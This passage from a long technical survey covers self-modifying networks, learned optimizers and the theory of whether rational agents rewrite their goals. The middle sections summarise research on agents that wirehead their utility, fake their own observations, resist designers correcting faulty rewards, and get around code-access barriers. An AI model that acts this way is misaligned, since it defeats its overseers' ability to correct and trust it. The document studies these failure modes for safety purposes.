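| Self-referential matrix, reset every 50 steps | 16.1 | 2.2 |

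DeltaNet scored 3.3 points more than the network with fixed weights, and the self-referential matrix added another 1.4, which is less than the variation between results. On the training levels, DeltaNet was slightly ahead. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from weights that change during play, whether or not the network can also change the rule that updates them. The learned rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, although they could have ranged from 0 to 1.

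Self-reference may help more when the task changes. In another experiment, the network classified handwritten characters and then, without warning, photographs. The self-referential matrix and DeltaNet were nearly equal on the characters, but the self-referential matrix classified 53.3 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4 percent for DeltaNet. When the network had only one task and saw five labeled photographs of each class, DeltaNet did better, with 62.7 percent correct compared with 61.4 percent.

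Kirsch and Schmidhuber proved that self-reference doesn't expand what a network can compute. A large enough network with fixed weights can store the self-referential network's changing weight matrix in its memory and update it in the same way. If an outer loop trains both networks, any advantage of the self-referential one must come from being easier to train or needing less computation. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) was a practical successor to *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix*. It used the same kind of matrix to find algorithms for learning a series of tasks, again by training only the initial weights.

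### Training through the agent's lifetime

An outer loop can also train the numbers that govern weight changes. Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, built an agent called MetODS, which has one layer of changing weights. The layer's activity *v* starts from the current observation, the previous action and the reward it earned. The layer then alternates between two operations:

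$$\text{read: } f(Wv)\qquad\qquad \text{write: } A\odot(vv^{\top})$$

A read passes the activity through the weights and then a nonlinear function *f*. A write strengthens or weakens the connections between active units, and the matrix *A* sets each connection's plasticity, or how much it can change. Learned coefficients mix each result with earlier ones. Each read uses the current weights and its result feeds into the next write, so the change to the weights depends on the weights themselves.

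In the maze test, an agent saw only a 3-by-3 patch of an 8-by-8 maze and had 100 steps to collect as much reward as possible. Each time it found the hidden target, it received a reward of 10 and was moved to a random place. MetODS earned 86.5 on average. RL², a network that keeps its weights fixed and adapts through its memory, earned 77.7. MAML, which adapts by taking gradient steps from trained starting weights, earned 14.95.

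RL² is the most informative comparison because it also adapts continually, whereas MAML normally needs several episodes to adapt. MetODS's lead over RL² is small compared with the spread in scores, which is about 47 for both learners. MetODS also found the target slightly sooner, after 14.7 steps compared with 16.2 for RL², and kept its lead in larger mazes it had not trained on. A simpler memory task gives direct evidence that the form of the update matters, because MetODS did worse when the layer had only one read and write per step or when all connections had the same plasticity.

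### Evolving networks with changeable connections

Evolution can replace gradient descent in the outer loop. Schmidgall (2020), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning through Evolving Self-Modifying Neural Networks*, used it to train a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of a random leg at the start of each session. Each connection in the robot's network had an ordinary weight *w* and a changing part *H*:

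$$x_t = f\big((w+\alpha H_t)\,x_{t-1}\big), \qquad H_{t+1} = H_t + M(x_t)\,x_{t-1}x_t$$

Here *x*ₜ₋₁ and *x*ₜ are the activities of the layers before and after the connection, and α scales the connection's changing part. A small additional network, *M*, adjusts how strongly joint activity changes the connection. The simulation kept *H* between −1 and 1, so connections could not grow without limit.

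The design came from *Backpropamine* (2020), which trained such networks by gradient descent. Schmidgall instead used an evolution strategy that adds random noise to the network's parameters, tests each variant for a full session, and shifts the parameters toward the variants that earned more reward. He used both this method and PPO to train networks with fixed connections and networks with changing connections. The evolved networks with changing connections consistently earned the most reward. They took 214.8 minutes to train, while the same kind of network took 968.8 minutes with PPO.

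Both networks could modify themselves, so the difference in training time is evidence for evolution as a training method. The reward comparison favors changing connections over fixed ones, but it does not show that *M* helped, because Schmidgall did not test a network with changing connections and a constant *M*. Research on plastic networks for robots has continued in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) and *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026).

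### Selection without an outer optimizer

Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to do without a separate procedure that proposes changes. In their method, fitness monotonic execution, all changes to the weights come from the networks themselves. It starts with a randomly initialized self-referential network, which runs for a while and modifies itself. The result joins a collection of earlier versions, and the method then picks a version to run next, favoring those with higher average reward.

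Fitness monotonic execution can return to any version still in its collection and run several at once, whereas the success-story algorithm keeps a single history.

Without an outer optimizer, any weight that the network cannot change keeps its random starting value. Self-reference therefore has an advantage in this setting, which the equivalence proof doesn't rule out.

In the first experiment, one option always gave a reward of 1 and the other gave 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the method produced a network that always chose the better option. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, worked equally well. The second task was Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing on this task and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps.

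Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that selection favored networks that were good at modifying themselves as well as at the task. That would explain the faster learning. A simpler possible explanation is that the outer-product updates suited Cartpole better from the start than hill climbing's fixed-size noise did. To separate the two explanations, one could put self-modification procedures from late in a run into networks with untrained policies and test whether they find improvements faster than the original random procedures.

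In a third experiment, the better option changed at random intervals. Networks learned to switch only if they received the reward as an input. Kirsch and Schmidhuber call their experiments minimal and leave open whether the selection procedure counts as a simple outer optimizer.

### A learning rule discovered across many agents

Researchers can also search for one learning rule and give it to many agents. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic ideas such as value functions. In December 2025, *Nature* published a rule that a Google DeepMind team, again including Oh, had discovered. According to the abstract quoted in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, the search used the combined experience of a population of agents in many complex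 environments. The resulting rule updates both an agent's policy and its predictions.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that agents trained with Disco57, a learning rule found by search, outscored agents using earlier hand-designed rules on Atari. They averaged 13.86 across the middle half of their normalized scores. The rule also transferred to ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which were not used in the search. A second version, Disco103, came from a search across more varied environments and did even better.

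The rule relies on predictions whose meaning the designers did not specify. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* reports that these predictions identify upcoming events such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's actions will be. The accompanying code, *DiscoRL*, includes the finished Disco103 rule, which stays fixed when used to train new agents.

The designs therefore differ in what still changes after training:

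| Design | Still changes | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Irie and colleagues | The whole weight matrix, until the episode ends | Its starting values |
| Chalvidal and colleagues | The weights of one layer | Plasticity and mixing coefficients |
| Schmidgall | The changing part of each connection | Ordinary weights, plasticity and the network *M* |
| Kirsch and Schmidhuber | All weights, with no separate training phase | The form of the update and the selection procedure |
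| Google DeepMind | The agent's policy and predictions | The discovered rule |

The discovered rule has been tested most broadly, but it changes least during use. The experiments used different tasks and controls, so we can't tell from their scores which way of obtaining a rule is best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) noted a severe lack of comparisons between such methods.

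### Optimizers that train one another

A learned optimizer, like the one in the earlier chaos experiment, must itself be trained, usually by a hand-designed optimizer such as Adam. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) showed that once trained, a learned optimizer could train new ones from scratch, much as a compiler can compile its own source code. But Adam or a similar method still had to train the first one.

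Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed this first step. They started with ten randomly initialized learned optimizers and used randomly chosen members of the group to train the others. Each optimizer practiced on many problems, including language modeling and image classification. Another optimizer then updated its weights using a gradient, which measures how changes to those weights would affect performance.

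At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged. The system used a form of population-based training, in which stronger members of a group replace weaker ones. About every three hours, it compared two optimizers on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that was training it. It therefore tended to remove optimizers that trained others badly. Half the time, it also assigned a new trainer from the group, so successful optimizers could train others.

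The system also sometimes changed the number of steps in each gradient calculation, switching among 200, 300, 400 and 800. Using fewer steps limits the chaos that can arise in long training runs.

After several days, the learned optimizers performed about as well as Adam with one learning rate for all tasks. They then began to improve faster, and by the end of the ten-day run they outperformed Adam even when the researchers tuned its learning rate for each task. The run used up to 120 million core-hours on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores. The comparison used the same task distribution the optimizers had trained on, so it does not show how they would perform on unfamiliar problems.

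Metz and colleagues attribute the acceleration to positive feedback, since better optimizers train their successors faster. The timing is consistent with this, but learning curves can also steepen when the optimizer stays the same. The paper reports no control run in which Adam trained the same population, so we can't tell how much of the acceleration came from self-training. It also reports no run without selection, which would help measure how much selection contributed to stability. The form of the optimizer network, the tasks, the gradient calculation and the selection procedure stayed fixed throughout.

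### Self-modifying language models

In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace this research from Schmidhuber's 1993 matrix to networks that discover their own learning algorithms. They argue that earlier systems had to search a vast space of weights or low-level code, and that language models make the search easier because these models can describe changes in words. Other researchers have built self-modification into the language model itself.

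*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model and its training procedure as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, the weights stay fixed while the model reads a text. The paper's model, HOPE, adds two components that can change during reading. One modifies itself by updating the small networks that produce its keys, values, learning rate and rate of forgetting. The other, the continuum memory system, has layers that update at different frequencies, so fast layers adapt to recent text and slow ones retain information for longer.

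Language-modeling tests compared the full model with versions that each lacked one component. The tests measured accuracy on common-sense reasoning questions and perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next piece of text.

| Version of HOPE | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 12.24 | 58.1% |
| Without the continuum memory system | 13.04 | 57.3% |
| With fixed key production | 13.77 | 56.9% |
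| With fixed value production | 13.90 | 55.1% |
| With fixed query production | 12.19 | 57.4% |
| Without weight decay | 13.71 | 57.2% |

Holding fixed how the model produces keys or values raised perplexity about twice as much as removing the added memory, so in this test more of the gain came from the self-modifying component. But removing weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights, raised perplexity by a similar amount, so a large increase may partly mean that the other settings no longer suit the altered model.

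Behrouz and colleagues also distinguish between adapting a component and letting it generate its own learning target, and they call only the second "self-modification". The tests held whole components fixed but did not replace self-generated targets with ordinary ones. They therefore show that adapting keys and values while reading helps, but not that the benefit comes from self-generated targets.

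For the continual-learning tests, the researchers kept the ordinary attention mechanism of existing Llama models and added only the continuum memory system. In one test, a model learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, from material in its context. The unmodified approach lost most of what it had gained, while a model with three additional memory levels did nearly as well as when it learned the languages separately. Any gain came from the added memory, because the models had no self-modifying component.

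HOPE also recognized every pattern in a set of artificial languages, including several on which a transformer scored zero. The 2022 self-referential matrix and an LSTM did equally well. An LSTM is an older kind of network with a changing memory and fixed weights, so these tasks did not require self-modification.

HOPE's practical advantage over both is that it can process many pieces of text in parallel during training. It does this by computing the keys, values and learning rates for a whole chunk of text from the weights it had when the chunk began. The rule that produces them therefore changes only between chunks.

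*VisionHOPE* (2026) applied the self-modifying component to image models without the continuum memory system. Unrestricted updates were unstable, so the model needed a way to control their size.

A simplified version of HOPE's update shows how such instability can arise. Suppose that a memory is a single number *m* and the key is 1. Let α be the share the memory retains, η the learning rate and *v̂* the target. Then

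$$m \leftarrow (\alpha-2\eta)\,m+\eta\,\hat v$$

With an outside target, the feedback gain is α − 2η. If α is 1 and η is 0.1, the gain is 0.8 and deviations fade. But HOPE generates the target from the memory itself, as *v̂* = *mv*, where *v* is the value. The gain is then

$$g=\alpha+\eta\,(v-2)$$

If *v* is 3, the gain rises to 1.1 and deviations grow by 10 percent per update. With α at 1, a smaller learning rate slows this growth but does not stop it. If the memory instead retains 95 percent of its content at each update, deviations fade once the learning rate falls below 0.05.

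## Would a rational agent choose to modify itself?

HOPE generates some of its own learning targets. An agent that could rewrite its goals as freely might choose one it can meet without doing anything useful. Theorists have asked whether a perfectly rational agent would do this, using idealized models in which the agent can change itself in any way at any time. The answer depends on whether the agent judges future outcomes by its current goals or by the goals it would have later, and on whether it foresees how a change will affect its behavior.

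### The argument for preserving goals

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. An agent decides whether to change itself as it decides anything else, by judging how well each option serves its current goals. A future version with different goals would pursue those instead, which would usually make the current goals less likely to be achieved.

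*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would then work against its original goal. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to protect its goals from change.

The same reasoning favors a faster algorithm or a better way of learning, since either helps with every later task. Omohundro therefore expects agents to improve how they pursue their goals while keeping the goals themselves. He also doubts that designers could prevent this. If they blocked access to the agent's code, the agent would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they made it averse to changing its code, it might build a separate program to do the forbidden computation.

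This argument is informal and concerns systems that did not exist in 2008. Everitt and colleagues formalized it and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

### A model with two-part actions

As described earlier, each action in their model combines a move in the world, *m*, with the name of the next policy, π. In a second version, it names the next utility function, *u*, instead:

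$$a_t=(m_t,\;\pi_{t+1})\qquad\text{or}\qquad a_t=(m_t,\;u_{t+1})$$

In the utility version, the agent chooses a utility function and then follows a policy that is optimal for it. If the agent can choose any utility function, it can also bring about any policy. For each policy, one can write a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise, which makes that policy optimal.

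Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and γ is again the discount factor. Everitt and colleagues judge every agent by its expected total utility under its original utility function, *u*₁, which they assume captures what the designers want. They also assume the agent's beliefs and utility functions are modification-independent, meaning they depend on what happens in the world and not on which modifications the agent has made.

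### Three ways to score the future

Let *h* be the history up to and including the present step, and let E stand for the average over the percepts the agent might receive. The three kinds of agent give an action these values:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1}(h)+\gamma V^{\pi}(h)\,]$$
$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t(h)+\gamma V_t^{\pi}(h)\,]$$
$$Q^{\text{realistic}}=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t(h)+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h)\,]$$

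In each line, *V* is the value of the future, calculated in the same way. A hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have after that step. An ignorant agent scores the whole future by its current utility function and assumes its current policy π will keep choosing its actions, whatever modification it makes. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts the future with π₍ₜ₊₁₎, the policy that results from its action.

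Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves and receives the game state and a reward between 0 and 1. Its original utility function equals the latest reward. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts the command setAgentUtility("return 1"), which replaces the utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9 and that good play earns an average of 0.6 per step. Once the utility function is constant, every move is equally good, so suppose the agent plays at random and earns 0.1 per step. A constant amount *c* per step has a discounted total of *c*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*c*. The agent can submit the command together with a good move, so it still earns 0.6 at the step where it makes the change.

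| Agent | Value of leaving itself unchanged | Value of setting utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent submits the command. The corresponding theorem is that a policy that always selects the constant utility function is optimal for such an agent in every situation. The proof is that no policy can score more than 1 per step, or 1/(1 − γ) in total, and this one reaches that limit whatever moves it makes. The result holds whether or not the agent foresees its later behavior, because it will approve of that behavior either way.

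After the change, the agent may care only about preventing anyone from changing its utility function back. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop, but it might instead not care whether anyone shut it down. They leave open which conditions lead to which result.

The ignorant agent values the two options equally. The theorem proves that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in a single self-modification. Both policies make the same move at that step, and the calculation assumes that their later moves are also the same, so the modification doesn't affect the value. Whether the agent submits the command therefore depends on how it breaks ties. If the command earned a bonus of 0.01, the agent would submit it and lose about 4.5 as a result. A robot makes the same kind of mistake if it damages its own circuits because its plans leave out the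 circuits' role in choosing its actions.

The realistic agent rejects the command because a future self that does not care about winning would win less often. By the theorem, if the agent's initial policy is optimal for the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under the original utility function.

The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose the current policy picks the best available action, which includes the choice of the next policy. If the next policy would act worse than the initial policy after some percept, choosing the initial policy instead would have a higher value, because the agent's beliefs give every percept a positive probability. The best action therefore never includes choosing such a policy. The next policy also picks the best available action, so the same argument applies at each later step.

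### What the realistic agent may still change

The theorem allows some modifications. If the random player in the example happened to choose good moves forever, the command would do no harm and the realistic agent might submit it. The agent may also adopt a successor that plays badly in situations it will never reach. For example, a chess agent that always opens with the king's pawn could switch to a policy that plays badly after any other opening.

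The realistic agent never needs to modify itself. If it would replace itself with a more defensive player after losing three games, a single policy that turns defensive after three losses would make exactly the same moves. Everitt and colleagues used this correspondence to prove that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself.

*Model-based Utility Functions*, by Bill Hibbard, contains an earlier proof that an optimal agent will not modify itself. If a different policy had a strictly higher value than the agent's own in some situation, it would have to do better after at least one possible observation. This is impossible, because the agent's policy selects the best combination of action and successor after every observation.

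Hibbard's proof requires the agent to keep its current policy whenever doing so is among the best options. Everitt and colleagues point out that with this tie-breaking rule, the conclusion also holds for ignorant agents, which always rate keeping and changing their policy equally. Hibbard therefore showed that some optimal policy does not modify itself, while their theorem covers all optimal policies, however they break ties. This is an advance for safety because designers want to know that none of the policies an agent might adopt will go wrong.

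*Model-based Utility Functions* explains why these results are consistent with a rational agent improving its predictions. An agent cannot use its current predictions of the future to recognize a more accurate predictor, because it would be judging the new predictor by the beliefs in question. It has to compare predictors on its past observations. This learning is part of how the agent works, so it involves no choice to self-modify.

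### When preserving goals is a problem

An agent that preserves its goals also preserves any mistakes its designers made in specifying them. If they defined the chess reward badly and later tried to correct it, a realistic agent would judge the correction by the faulty reward function and resist it.

Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem for agents that are supposed to learn what people value. If learning works by replacing the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns, because each replacement would lead it away from what it values now.

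A design that Dewey proposed in 2011 avoids this conflict by giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed. The agent scores a history by averaging the functions' values, weighted by these probabilities. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this average is itself one unchanging utility function. New evidence changes which outcomes the agent prefers without changing the function, so the agent has no reason to stop learning in order to preserve its goals.

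A realistic agent may also remove its own exploration, because an agent that sometimes tries a random action expects less reward than one that always takes the action it believes best. Removing exploration exposes the agent to the hot stove effect.

### Agents that fake their inputs or can lose their code

A realistic agent will not replace its utility function, but it may tamper with the information the function receives. For example, the chess agent could alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened, and the theorem does not rule this out.

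Ring and Orseau studied this possibility with a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They modeled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and needs more computation than any real machine could provide. They support most of their results with arguments because they could not always give full proofs.

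An agent that seeks reward will use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box being there, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than *P* per step, while not using it is worth less than *P r̄* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If *r̄* is 0.6, this happens once the agent is about 71 percent sure that the box exists.

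Ring and Orseau argue that an agent will also use the box if its goal is defined by its observations or if it earns utility by predicting them correctly. An agent that seeks knowledge has no such incentive, because it gains utility by ruling out possible environments and can learn nothing about the world outside the box from observations it wrote itself.

The environment can then also read and write the agent's code. In a simple case, the program can only be the original agent or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box's output to 0. The original agent uses the box to keep its reward at 1, so it receives full reward exactly when its code is intact. Its utility function is then the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its original code. The reward-seeking agent and the survival-seeking agent therefore behave identically if both already know how their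 environment works.

Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way, but their argument does not prove this. The result also depends on the reward-seeking agent in the special case still being able to see what is happening outside while it receives its false reward. Agents that predict or pursue goals have to replace their observations with false ones, which blinds them to threats. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

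A survival-seeking agent may also stop exploring. Suppose an environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this deletion likely enough, it will never take the action again, so it will never find out if the environment later becomes harmless.

*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent compute utility from its learned model of the environment, as a remedy for false observations. In one example, the agent observes a variable that is predictable on three of every four steps and random on the fourth. It scores 1 when it correctly anticipates the variable and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 if it keeps observing the variable, but only 0.5 if it overwrites its observations, because it then loses track of the variable. The agent therefore chooses not to overwrite them.

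This works because the agent needs fresh observations to stay accurate. In a fully predictable environment, it could learn everything once and would no longer need new observations to stay accurate. The designers must also describe the variable well enough for the agent to find it in whatever model it learns.

### Limited computation and imperfect foresight

The theorems about self-modification assume that the agent can calculate the best action. Hibbard made this assumption explicit when he restated his result. A real agent can't reliably find the best action, so a change that makes it faster or gives it more memory can raise its expected utility. The conclusion that modification never helps therefore doesn't hold for a real agent, although the agent still has a reason to keep its goals.

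Hibbard simulated two players of matching pennies to test how much difference computing resources can make. In this game, one player wins if both show the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. Each player learned its opponent's habits using a table that grew when the player won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices made the contest stable, because an opponent cannot learn to predict them.

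Limited storage may give an agent a reason to edit its utility function. Omohundro notes that if the function takes up a lot of space, the agent might delete parts it never expects to use. If the agent is wrong about which parts it will need, the deletion changes its goals.

The realistic agent also has to know which of its actions modify it and how each possible successor would behave. If the chess agent did not know the command's effect, it would be no safer than an ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues suggest that future work should let the agent learn the effects of self-modification. Even with unlimited time, an agent may be unable to work out what its successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain that giving an agent too much power to reason about itself leads to inconsistency, while giving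 it too little can make it reject obviously good changes. Later work uses a similar model to study agents that make mistakes.

In the 2012 model by Orseau and Ring, the environment computes the agent and produces the agent's next program at every step. The designer must choose the best initial program up to a given length. Hibbard observes that the framework covers almost any way an agent might evolve but gives no method for finding the probabilities of the possible successors. We therefore cannot determine from the framework alone whether a particular agent would keep its goals.

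### When others reward a change of goals

The remaining assumption, modification-independence, fails for utility when an agent cares directly about what its own goals are. Omohundro gives the example of an agent whose utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. This agent does best by replacing its utility function with one that is always zero. A more familiar case is a person who would hate to want to kill people, even if they were guaranteed never to act on the desire.

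Modification-independence fails for beliefs when someone else can inspect the agent's goals and respond to them. *AGI-08 Talk* credits Carl Shulman with an example in which an agent adds a desire for retribution to its utility function and shows the change to a potential attacker.

Suppose an agent has goods worth 10, and a thief can take 6 of them. Retaliating would cost the agent 2 and the thief 8. After a theft, an agent that values only its goods has no reason to pay 2 for revenge, so a thief who can read its utility function will steal, and the agent is left with 4. If the agent visibly adopts a strong desire for retribution, the thief can expect to lose 2 overall and will stay away, so the agent keeps all 10.

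The agent might still meet a thief who steals regardless. It would then pay for its revenge and be left with 2. If this happens with probability *p*, the change is worth making by the agent's original goals as long as

$$10(1-p)+2p>4,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p<0.75$$

A realistic agent would therefore change its goals here. It would decide this the same way it decided to refuse the chess command, by foreseeing the consequences of the change and scoring them with its current utility function. But the proof that its successors all serve the original goals assumes that the world treats every successor alike. That assumption fails here because the thief treats an agent that desires retribution differently from one that doesn't.

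Goal preservation also makes the threat credible. Once the agent has modified itself to want revenge, it judges any further change by its new utility function, so it has no reason to drop that desire after a theft. For the same reason, it might keep taking revenge at a loss to itself long after thieves have stopped reading its code.

An agent may also refuse to change its goals because the reward is too small. In the online post *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, a mother offers to pay for her child's lunch if the child becomes repulsed by eating animals. The child can modify itself and cannot lie to her undetected. It declines because it values eating meat in the future more than a free lunch. By the same reasoning, it would accept a large enough payment.

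The post argues that people are rarely offered rewards for changing their own values, because they find it hard to make such changes and to prove that they have done so. AI systems could do both, so they might occasionally face these offers. Whoever makes the offer must be able to inspect the change reliably, because an agent that could fake it would collect the reward and keep its original goals.

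## Can an agent prove that a change to itself will help?

The "realistic" agent defined by Everitt and colleagues rejects harmful changes because it can foresee how every possible successor would behave. No real program can do this in general, but a program may be able to prove particular facts about a successor. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses such proofs to decide when to rewrite itself.

### How the machine works

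The machine has a single life of *N* time steps. Its initial program contains a problem solver, which interacts with the environment, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. The problem solver can be any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Utility is typically the total reward that the machine can expect from the present step *t* to the end of its life:

$$u=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(t)+r(t+1)+\dots+r(N)\,]$$

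The proof searcher starts from axioms that the designers build into the program:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Environment axioms describe what the designers know about how the environment responds. This may be as little as a set of probability distributions that includes the true one.
- Reward and utility axioms define which inputs count as reward, what each computation costs and what total the machine should maximize.
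- Initial-state axioms give the starting contents of the memory, including the program itself.
- Standard axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of text strings.

A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own source code.

To extend a proof, the searcher can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record the observed contents of part of the memory as a fact. It has no other way to add a line, so it can't write down an invalid proof. The machine carries out a candidate rewrite once it has proved a target theorem:

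$$u(\text{rewrite at } t_1) > u(\text{continue unchanged at } t_1)$$

The time *t*₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time, and the machine waits until then to switch. The rewrite may even replace the axioms.

The searcher runs short programs that generate proofs, and it divides its time among them using a version of Levin search, the method from the maze experiments. A program with six instructions, each with a probability of one in ten, gets about a millionth of the search time, so finding its proof takes on the order of a million times as long as running that program alone. This factor stays the same however hard the problem is, so the usual measures of algorithmic efficiency leave it out, but it matters a great deal for a machine with a limited lifetime. The machine may rewrite the searcher to reduce the factor if it can prove that the change will help.

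### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any rewrite that the machine carries out after proving a target theorem. If the axioms are consistent, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one later.

This follows almost directly from the target theorem. A machine that leaves itself unchanged keeps searching for proofs, so the value of staying unchanged already includes the value of any rewrite the search might find later.

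Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns a reward of 1 per step. It finds rewrite A, which would raise the reward to 2 per step but delete the proof searcher. If it kept searching, it would find rewrite B after another 100 steps and earn 3 per step from then on.

| Choice | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never change | 1,000 |
| Adopt A now | 2,000 |
| Keep searching, then adopt B | 100 + 2,700 = 2,800 |
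| Adopt a version of A that keeps the searcher, then B | 200 + 2,700 = 2,900 |

A machine that compared A only with its current behavior would adopt it and miss a better option. The Gödel machine rejects A because the target theorem for A is false. It would accept the version that keeps the searcher if it could prove the target theorem for that version. A single proof must therefore cover how a change affects all later changes, which is why Schmidhuber describes the levels of learning to learn as collapsing into one.

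"Optimal" here is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the initial proof searcher and the machine's resources. A rewrite can count as optimal even when a better one exists, if the searcher would never find the better one. Consistent axioms can still describe the environment falsely, and a machine with false axioms could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

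A machine of this kind must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that people face the same limits of provability. But people and learning systems often adopt changes based on evidence rather than proof, as the success-story algorithm does.

### The problem of trusting a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve building very similar agents, so that the same design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward design fails for a reason from mathematical logic.

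Fallenstein and Soares use a simple agent to explain the difficulty. One component, which is not fully trusted, suggests an action along with a proof that the action is at least as good as a fallback action. A second component checks the proof in a formal system *T*. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise.

Suppose the agent is considering a rewrite into a successor of the same design, which also uses *T*. The natural argument for approving the rewrite has four steps:

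1. The successor will depart from its fallback only if it has a proof in *T* that the alternative is at least as good.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its fallback.
4. Its fallback is at least as good as the current agent's fallback, so the rewrite is safe.

Designers could justify the original agent in the same way. But the agent must make the argument inside *T*, where step 2 becomes the claim that whatever *T* proves is true.

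Löb's theorem shows why this fails. In words, if a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves" and □φ for "*T* proves φ":

$$\text{if } T\vdash\Box\varphi\to\varphi,\text{ then } T\vdash\varphi$$

The theorem holds for any system with a computable list of axioms that is strong enough to reason about its own proofs. Its proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent, within *T*, to "if ψ is provable, then φ":

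1. If *T* proves ψ, it also proves the equivalent statement □ψ → φ.
2. If *T* proves ψ, it can also prove that it does, so it proves □ψ.
3. Together these give a proof of φ. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption, *T* proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □ψ → φ.
5. This last statement is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ. It therefore proves □ψ, and by step 4 it proves φ.

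Let φ(*a*) mean "action *a* is at least as good as the fallback". The natural argument requires *T* to prove □φ(*a*) → φ(*a*) for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove φ(*a*) for every such action, including disastrous ones.

The same assumption applied to the statement 0 = 1 would let *T* prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, and an inconsistent system proves every statement, so the agent could approve any rewrite. With an ordinary system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent can't take step 2, so it can't use this argument to approve even an obviously safe successor.

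The obstacle concerns proofs the agent has not yet seen. The agent could check a proof its successor had already produced and accept the conclusion, but an improved successor is useful largely because it will find proofs the current agent has not found. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, therefore asks how an agent can reason reliably about future versions that are far more intelligent than itself.

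### Why more trust can be dangerous

Giving the agent the missing assumption leads to a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice again.

The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that it can wait, since the button gets pressed in both cases. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

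An agent that uses ZFC can't complete this argument because it can't assume that its successor's proof is correct. It therefore presses the button. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle must let the agent trust its successors enough to approve good ones without letting it put off its task forever.

### Ways around the obstacle

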